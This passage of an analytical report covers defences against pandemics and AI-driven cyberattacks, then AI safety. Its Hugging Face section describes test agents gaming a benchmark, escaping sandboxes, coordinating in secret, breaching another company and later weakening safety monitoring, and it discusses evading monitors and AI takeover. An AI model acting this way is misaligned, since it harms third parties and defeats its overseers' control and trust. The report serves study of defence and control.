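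Two partial measures can together stop an epidemic that neither would stop alone. In a hypothetical outbreak, each patient infects three others. If 60 per cent of transmission happens in treated rooms and the treatment prevents 80 per cent of that, each patient infects 1.56 others, and the epidemic grows more slowly. If masks then prevent 40 per cent of the remaining transmission, the number drops to 0.94 and the epidemic shrinks.

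The benefit of masks depends on people wearing them. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) randomised 600 Bangladeshi villages. Free masks and promotion raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. Respirators protect much better than the cloth and surgical masks in that trial. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 respirator cuts the airborne particles its wearer inhales to a tenth. Stockpiling respirators for nurses, power workers and food suppliers could keep essential services running in a severe epidemic.

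Early detection gives other public health defences more time to work. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered children an extra vaccine dose before anyone there was known to be paralysed. Such tests look for a known pathogen. To find an unknown one, laboratories have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common, which costs more. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected, rather than one in 1,000, gives 13 days' more warning, which is useful only if officials act on it.

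In October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

### Comparing the barriers

DNA screening covers attackers who avoid a closed model's refusals by using an open-weight model or no AI at all, because they still have to buy DNA. It doesn't stop an attacker who gets hold of a live pathogen and so doesn't need a synthetic one. The two defences therefore cover some of each other's gaps. Training models to refuse also protects screening itself, because an AI agent that helps a customer disguise an order makes screening less effective.

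Screening is also cheap. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding pandemics, whose likelihood nobody can measure, but screening would still break even if the true benefit were only about 29% of the estimate.

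The same £60 million would buy the materials for roughly a million of the $75 air filters, at recent exchange rates. The filters would protect only the rooms they stood in, and schools would have to maintain them. But they would reduce influenza and other ordinary infections every winter even if no attack ever came, whereas screening brings hardly any benefit unless someone attempts an attack.

One reason to start with screening is that its rules can take effect within a year or two, while refitting a country's buildings takes much longer. The Institute for Progress presents screening as a way to gain time for broader defences. Gronvall, unlike the writers from Sentinel Bio, doesn't work for a funder of screening. She too considers it necessary, but as one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that would help against any pandemic.

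## Can software and infrastructure be hardened faster than AI finds flaws?

Software needs repeated repair, unlike an air filter, which a school can leave running for years because it removes new germs as well as old ones. Attackers get in through particular mistakes in programs, and people keep finding more of them. A developer who learns of a mistake can write one correction, or patch, for every user, but it protects only the computers whose owners install it.

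### The window of exposure

The window of exposure starts when an attacker first has a working method of exploiting a flaw and ends when the computer's owner installs the fix. Each computer has its own window, because owners install fixes at different times. If the owner installs the fix before any attacker has a working method, there is no window.

Suppose a web company and a water utility use the same program, which has a serious flaw. The company installs the fix the day after it appears. The utility installs it on day 130, when it next stops the plant for maintenance.

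| | Without AI | With AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can use the flaw | Day 20 | Day 12 |
| Developer publishes the fix | Day 40 | Day 12 |
| Web company installs it | Day 41 | Day 13 |
| Water utility installs it | Day 130 | Day 130 |
| **Web company's window** | **21 days** | **1 day** |
| **Water utility's window** | **110 days** | **118 days** |

Without AI, the attackers find the flaw 20 days before the developer publishes a fix. With AI, the developer finds and fixes the flaw first, but the fix shows which lines of code changed, and the attackers' AI works out the flaw from them within hours. The company is much safer as a result, but the utility is slightly worse off because the attackers learn of the flaw sooner and the maintenance date stays the same.

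Attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, about 90 minutes after an emergency patch came out on 17 July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Site owners who were slow to patch could still use a firewall, which blocks suspicious requests. But Wordfence gave only its paying customers a firewall rule against the attack that day, and users of its free version had to wait until 16 August, according to the firm's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

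Patching a flaw quickly does much less good when attackers have already been using it for a long time. The company behind cPanel, a program for managing web servers, released a fix on 28 April 2026, about 28 hours after confirming a report of a flaw. More than 98 per cent of cPanel servers worldwide were later running an updated version, according to the company's *CVE-2026-41940*. However, a hosting company's chief executive, cited by Patch Day Alert, said attackers had been using the flaw since at least late February. If so, even owners who installed the fix on the first day had been exposed for about two months. Someone had also reportedly told the company about the flaw two weeks earlier, but it replied that nothing was wrong, and the 28 hours do not include that delay.

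### Where AI saves time

AI has sped up the search for flaws more than any other stage. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Horne thinks AI has made it easy to find weaknesses that people had tolerated for years, rather than creating new ways to attack.

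AI can also draft a fix and check that the original attack no longer works. Testing takes longer because someone has to make sure the fix does not break other software. The security team for PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, is a small group of volunteers and contractors. According to Daubois (2026), *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, a team member has to read every report and try to reproduce it before anyone gives a verdict. AI-assisted researchers now send far more reports. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

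Patch installation has sped up least, especially in utilities and hospitals. Water treatment plants run day and night, and operators often can't restart a controller without stopping the process it controls. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to test and approve a fix, then cancel appointments to install it. Both keep equipment for decades, sometimes long after the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Their caution is reasonable, since a faulty patch on a dosing pump could do as much harm as an intruder. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also attributes the delays to organisations buying "tech on the cheap". It warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

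Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, thinks that AI favours attackers for now because defenders cannot use it as freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server can try the next one. A hospital that lets an AI agent install fixes is responsible for every crash, so it will want a person to approve each step.

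### How well can AI break into a defended network?

The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break in without help. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it over five months, and unlike earlier networks of this kind, it had no weak path planted for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

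GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. At the typical price, an attacker could try a thousand networks for $168,000. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded against real companies, the attacker would break into ten networks for under $17,000 each.

The test conditions helped the models. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of a security team probably mattered a good deal, because when the testing company Irregular examined GPT-6 Astra, the model succeeded every time at finding and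 exploiting flaws but only 52 per cent of the time at evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Scores on older tests can exaggerate how well models do against up-to-date software. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench test but 39 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the older flaws.

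Even so, the institute thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI reserves that level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Irregular's result fits that rating less well, but it is for the weaker model. The tests consistently show that these models can get into many ordinary company networks, which are less well defended than Zero Energy.

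Criminals have so far used simpler methods. In September and again in early November, officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of fixes. On 24 November, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited no new weaknesses, so most of their victims could presumably have kept them out with existing fixes and precautions.

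### AI on the defenders' side

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether AI could find and fix software flaws with no human help. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' systems searched large open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of those. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

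These systems found and fixed flaws for about the price of one AI break-in at Zero Energy, but the attacker's $168 bought control of a network, while DARPA's $152 bought work on a piece of code. Somebody still had to persuade the program's maintainers to accept the patch and its users to install it. The final is also more than a year old, and today's models would very likely do better.

AI companies have since tried to give defenders a head start by letting them use strong models that aren't available to the public. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gave open-source projects access to its restricted hacking models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's maintainers, also worked with the open-source security project Alpha-Omega to scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Open-source projects are a sensible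 place to start, because one fix to PHP can protect millions of websites whose owners know nothing about security.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In 2024, a developer fixing something else saw the first signs of a flaw in PHP. PHP limits the memory each website request can use, and a request that reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment could leave behind half-built data that PHP would later treat as complete. Nobody could find a way to attack the flaw at the time, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking other programmers' add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus, could not agree, and kept putting the work aside. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

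AI-assisted researchers showed that the flaw was dangerous. The security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet on 30 July 2026. On 11 August it reported that an attacker with no password could use the flaw to run any code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz did so on 24 August. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that it took two weeks to get from the stalled bug to a working attack.

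The foundation then made the fix its top priority, and the companies involved kept the flaws secret for ten weeks. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The foundation brought the release forward by a day. Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, published software containing it. Attackers could therefore study the fix before most users could install it (Greig, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026). The official release came at 13:40 UTC that day, nearly 23 hours after the leak began, and a volunteer prepared installable packages (EconoTimes, *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff*, 2026).

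Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline rather than wait, and others, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, limited access to theirs. In Haddon's terms, they separated the hazard from what needed protection, which works against any attack but also shuts out legitimate visitors. As Popular AI (2026) warns in *PHP2Shell*, these shutdowns are not evidence that anyone had hacked the sites.

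Servers whose owners installed the patch that afternoon may never have been exposed to a working attack. The foundation had watched several supposed attack programs circulate overnight and found none that worked. Other owners will never install the patch. The security service VirusTotal counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on old versions that the project no longer fixes. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might not receive a patch.

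Reports of the outcome conflict. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote on 30 October that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". Five days later, the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack as ravaging servers, and by 19 November Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited". Attackers may have exploited unpatched servers in the meantime, or the writers may have meant different things by exploitation. Headlines are weak evidence either way. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the web as a whole kept working through the most dangerous week.

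In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. A successful emergency response and a false alarm can look the same afterwards. But Calif had shown that the attack worked on a common type of server with default settings, so the danger was real even if the number of attackers was uncertain.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. The claim is plausible because nobody had noticed an attack, but it is hard to prove because attacks can go unnoticed. Attackers used the cPanel flaw for about two months before its developer published a fix.

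Two days after the patch, someone published details of another serious flaw in PHP, and the release due to fix it came four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### How long is the head start?

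In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. Defenders therefore have roughly that long after a closed model can find a new kind of flaw before anyone can download a model that does the same. They have that time only because of the refusals and safeguards on closed models, so spending on those makes spending on hardening more useful, but the delay helps little unless defenders use it to fix flaws.

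In the PHP case, 83 days passed between the start of Calif's audit and the release of the patch. If a similar audit took as long and began as soon as a new model appeared, defenders would have about 100 to 130 days to install the patch before open-weight models caught up. That is plenty of time for a website that updates automatically. But a plant that stops for maintenance once a year would have only about a three in ten chance of stopping in that period, and a server running an abandoned version of PHP would not benefit at all.

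Some attackers won't have to wait six months. They can buy illegally resold access to closed models, as the NCSC has seen them do, or trick a model into helping. Attackers also need much less skill once a patch is public, because a weaker model may be able to work out the flaw from the fix even if it couldn't have found the flaw on its own.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

Patching fixes one flaw at a time, so the work never ends. Other changes remove every flaw of a certain type, including those nobody has found. These changes are passive protection in Haddon's sense, because owners don't have to install fixes for those flaws.

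Memory-safe programming languages are the most developed example. PHP's core is mostly written in C, which leaves programmers to track which memory is in use, and both October flaws were mistakes of that kind. Languages such as Rust check memory use automatically and reject or stop most programs that get it wrong. Google reported in 2024 that memory mistakes had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent. Its programmers had mostly left the old code alone and written new code in safer languages, which is much cheaper than rewriting the old code.

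Other types of flaw would remain after the change. WordPress's own code is in PHP, which manages memory for the programmer, yet the July attack relied partly on SQL injection, in which a program treats a visitor's text as a database command. Thousands of add-ons depend on how PHP's core works now, so rewriting it would also run into the problem that stalled the fix in 2024.

Machine-checked code goes further, because programmers state exactly what a program must do and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C, whose proof took researchers roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, proving a whole operating system correct would take too much work to be practical. AI models have become good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the work required should fall a long way. However,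 a proof covers only what programmers thought to specify, and it assumes the hardware works as described.

Isolation limits what an intruder can reach, which suits equipment that owners can't patch quickly. In a DARPA project in the 2010s, engineers used seL4 to divide up the computer of an unmanned helicopter. They gave professional hackers control of one compartment, and the hackers could not reach the flight controls. A water company can similarly run its pumps on a separate network, or use a device that lets readings out but no commands in. Such barriers matter more now that models can attack industrial equipment. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries. Isolation reduces the ways in but doesn't close them all, because staff still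 carry laptops and memory sticks between networks.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC similarly advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch the remaining ones within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A utility that can't patch that quickly has even more reason to connect fewer systems.

Cryptography may need the largest replacement. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the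 first half of 2027.

No patch can repair an encryption algorithm whose mathematics is weak. Every program and device that uses it must switch to another, and messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded remain at risk. That is a reason to switch before an attack exists, but the replacements are newer and have had less scrutiny. In 2022 two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate for a further post-quantum standard, even though experts had studied it for years. Engineers can reduce this risk by using an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both.

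### Does more investment favour attackers or defenders?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later. In a land war between two small armies, for example, a larger attacking force can exploit gaps in a thinly held border. If both armies keep growing, the defenders eventually have enough troops to cover the whole border.

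They expected the search for software flaws to follow a similar course, and a calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them. The developer fixes every flaw the defenders find, and a share *q* of computer owners install the fixes. The average computer then has 100 × *p* × (1 − *pq*) unfixed flaws that attackers know about.

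| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs fixes | Usable flaws if half of owners do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

If everyone installs fixes, better search tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help defenders. There is such a turning point only when *q*, the share of owners who install fixes, is more than one half. If only half install them, each improvement in the tools leaves the average computer worse off. Talos expected about half of PHP systems to receive the October patch.

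In 2026, maintainers found seven more critical flaws within a month of an emergency, and Linux kernel maintainers fixed a thousand flaws in a month. This suggests that the search is still at an early stage and many flaws probably remain. Programmers also keep adding code with new flaws, so the supply may never run out unless they change how they write it.

Defenders may do better than the calculation implies. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, which suggests that people with similar tools tend to find the same flaws. If attackers do too, defenders will fix more of the flaws that attackers would have used than they would if the two groups searched independently. But owners who never install fixes do not benefit, and each published patch adds to their risk by revealing a flaw that attackers might not have found.

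Better tools for finding flaws are a good investment for software that updates itself, such as web browsers and phone operating systems. A hospital with a ten-year-old scanner, or a utility that can install fixes only once a year, gains more from isolating or replacing its equipment.

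## Do external defences work against a misaligned AI?

Isolating a hospital's old scanner from the network blocks any attack that would have reached it that way, whether a criminal directs the attack or an AI agent acts on its own. Defenders can therefore protect themselves without knowing a misaligned AI's goals, which even its developers may not know.

The best test of this reasoning so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's defences would have worked the same way if OpenAI had intended harm, though the company's chief executive later said he believed it had not.

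### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and had switched off the safeguards that block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, mostly to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The table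 combines this account with OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared service for downloading software | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
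| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service, which failed | OpenAI replaced the service and restarted its tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' access keys | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and moved through its systems | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI responded to an alert, stopped the test and realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

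If "the event" is the agents' time inside Hugging Face's systems, it lasted from 11 to 13 July.

### Before the event

Much of the trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's own trials. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

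A better-behaved model would have reported that it couldn't do the task and stopped, but OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles instead. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

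The agents' motive would have been hard to predict, but the precautions that keep out thieves would still have helped against the attack. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, and OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted them. But the agents had read the paper that describes the test, and wrongly concluded that the system would also check how they had obtained each answer. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool that check.

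Several of those precautions were missing. Flaws in Hugging Face's software for processing datasets allowed an uploader to run code on its servers, and some users had left their access keys on the public web. At OpenAI, the shared download service gave supposedly isolated agents a way to exchange messages and get out of their sandboxes. A sandbox is a safeguard because the developer places it around the model, but like hardening, it is supposed to work however the model behaves.

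An easier change might have been enough. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to as little as 1 per cent of its former level. This is the company's own estimate, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess safeguards. The result is also weak evidence of how a model that disregards its instructions would behave.

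### During the event

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and copied four private code repositories. According to Fortune (2026), most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. But an agent can try again almost immediately after a failure, and the few actions that worked were enough to cause this breach.

A better-behaved model would have refused to join the attack. More than 90 per cent of 533 agents already using the message board took part, although agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that declined altogether.

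The agents' behaviour still limited the damage. One noted that it could delete Hugging Face's machines but left them alone. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who found that when the agents sent destructive commands to the cloud service, they only asked it to simulate them. Hugging Face's barriers had already failed, so an AI with the same access and worse intentions could probably have done far more harm.

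A better-defended target would have caught the agents sooner. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. Access limits inside the network did stop one agent from reading stored secrets. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but it had some luck, because many of them, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.

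### After the event

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI started later because it didn't know that its agents were involved. Those agents had left the means to forge administrator access in shared storage, and on 19 July agents running a different model found and used them. If OpenAI had cleaned up a week earlier, the second group of agents would have found nothing there.

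An honest agent could have ended the affair much sooner by telling someone. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but found none that did so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been about 70 per cent. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so the true chance could have been much lower. Developers can change the environment by giving agents a way to report, but this helps only if the model is disposed to use it.

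OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the company designed the monitoring knowing what to look for. People also have to act on an alert, and in June they had let the test continue. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

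### An opponent more capable than the defenders

A barrier works the same way whatever an intruder's aims, but its effectiveness depends on the intruder's ability. Suppose a company has 100 possible ways into its network and each is 99 per cent likely to be secure. A burglar with time to try five of them has about a 5 per cent chance of getting in. An AI that can try all 100 has a 63 per cent chance against the same defences. A more capable AI would also find ways in that the company had never listed.

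People disagree about how soon such an opponent might exist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports the warning but worries more about people who use AI to hurt others.

Defenders may also depend on the AI they are defending against. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI now plans to have its models search for weaknesses in the systems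 that contain them. A misaligned model doing that job could leave out a weakness it found and exploit it later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add a third argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers usually master a difficult technology by failing and trying again. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone or take permanent control would need to succeed only once, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Methods tested on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one.

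This would undermine Haddon's approach. His matrix has a row for measures after the event, which would be empty here. Researchers also improved road safety by studying thousands of crashes, and a catastrophe of this kind would leave no such record. But alignment would have to work the first time too, so the argument doesn't favour spending on alignment instead of external defences. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build such a system, which is the first of Haddon's ten strategies.

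### What capability doesn't remove

Even an intelligent AI has physical needs. *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (SE Gyges, 2026) points out that current systems need electricity, hardware and human maintenance around the clock, so people can turn them off. OpenAI did this, and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. But that was more than two weeks after the agents set up their second message board, because people don't turn off an AI until they know they need to. The agents had also taken over a rented machine outside OpenAI and used it as a base for the attack. If an AI could copy itself onto many such machines, turning off one of them would not stop it.

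Limits built into equipment are more dependable. The water utility's small dosing pump and manual valves would constrain even a very capable AI. The AI might persuade a worker to turn a valve, so the utility would also need to require two people to agree before anyone turns one. Many institutions already impose similar limits. Banks delay unusual transfers and DNA suppliers check their customers, which slows any AI that has to act through other people. These checks are less reliable than a small pump because people must apply them properly every time.

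Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face first noticed the attack because it was using language models to sort its security alerts. It then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than the usual days. Its staff tried leading commercial models for this work, but the models' safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model without those safeguards, which it ran on its own computers. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. Other companies would do well to join before they need it.

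Another advantage of GLM-5.2 was that a different developer had trained it, so it was less likely to share the attackers' faults or cooperate with them. Defenders can use models from several developers for this reason, but this won't be enough if the misaligned AI is far more capable than every other model.

The "only once" argument can also favour defenders when defences detect and delay attacks, because an attacker has to avoid notice at every step and defenders may need to notice just one. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, defenders will detect it 88 per cent of the time. Every extra barrier adds steps and gives people longer to respond. A more capable AI would reduce this advantage too. If it needed only 10 steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of detection, defenders would catch it 18 per cent of the time.

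Much therefore depends on whether smaller failures come before serious ones. The July attack suggests that they sometimes do, because the agents had been misusing the same service since May. It also shows that people can see early signs and carry on anyway. External defences are worth having against AI agents like these, which made thousands of failed attempts and left records of them. Against an AI far more capable than its defenders, physical limits would probably work best and defences that rely on noticing an attack would work worst, but nobody has been able to test this.

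### Were the agents "going rogue"?

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026), an essay in *Noema*, disputes that the Hugging Face attack in July was a case of rogue AI. It argues that a general intelligence can question whether to pursue a plan that has stopped making sense, as a person told to pass a test at any cost eventually would. Language models can't do this, according to the essay, because they only continue a story that their instructions began. An all-powerful AI that carries out a foolish command to the letter is therefore a contradiction, since it would be fully general yet lack the ability that general intelligence consists of. The attack would then be evidence of how limited AI still is.

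The agents' records partly support this. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway, but others changed course. For example, when one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be improper, and the first dropped the idea.

The claim of a contradiction is less convincing. An AI could understand that people would object to its plan and pursue it anyway, just as a fraudster knows the victim's wishes and acts against them. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this distinction between understanding what people want and caring about it. According to the magazine Arc's summary, they hold that values and capabilities are independent, so a system can become more capable without coming to care about human values.

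The dispute made no practical difference to Hugging Face, which had to rebuild the same machines either way, but it matters more for planning. If Archer is right, defenders will face persistent agents that cannot reconsider a bad plan, and good barriers should keep working against them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the barriers that worked in 2026 could fail against later systems.

### When institutions depend on AI

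People have to maintain barriers, enforce rules and decide when to use an off switch. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of the institutions that do this work without any attack or any AI seeking power. Governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers can put pressure on them, but also because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of national output. If AI did most of the work, institutions would need people less and have less reason to look after them.

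Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-funded states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. An army of machines would remove another check, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on them may fall behind its rivals.

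Some remedies could make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need. But they lose political influence, because the government no longer depends on them and they now rely on it for their income.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not sufficient to prevent people from losing influence to AI, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Even if every AI did what its owner asked, each owner could still have good reasons to replace staff with AI, and the combined effect could be one nobody wanted. Barriers against intruders don't help either, because people would be handing over control voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find ways to measure how much influence people have lost, which might at least provide a warning.

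Their argument is about incentives, and its most extreme outcomes assume that AI can replace people in almost every role. Institutions may also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But it still needs its citizens' labour, taxes and military service, so its experience is only weak evidence of what would happen if a state needed none of these.

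Defending against AI attacks adds to the pressure to rely on AI. Using AI, Hugging Face learned in hours what human analysts would have taken days to learn. Choosing the faster method is reasonable, but if companies stop employing people who can do the analysis, nobody will be able to tell when the AI gets it wrong. A water utility can keep some of this ability by having staff run the plant by hand a few times a year, though it will be paying for skills it rarely uses.

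## What limits the damage once harm has begun?

A water utility can prepare for the post-event phase, after an attack has succeeded, by practising running its plant by hand. Alignment can do least in this phase, because training a model doesn't return stolen files or revive a patient. People have to notice the harm, stop it spreading, restore what they can and learn enough to prevent the next case. Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from harms that didn't involve AI.

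### How Australia found out about the Medicare breach

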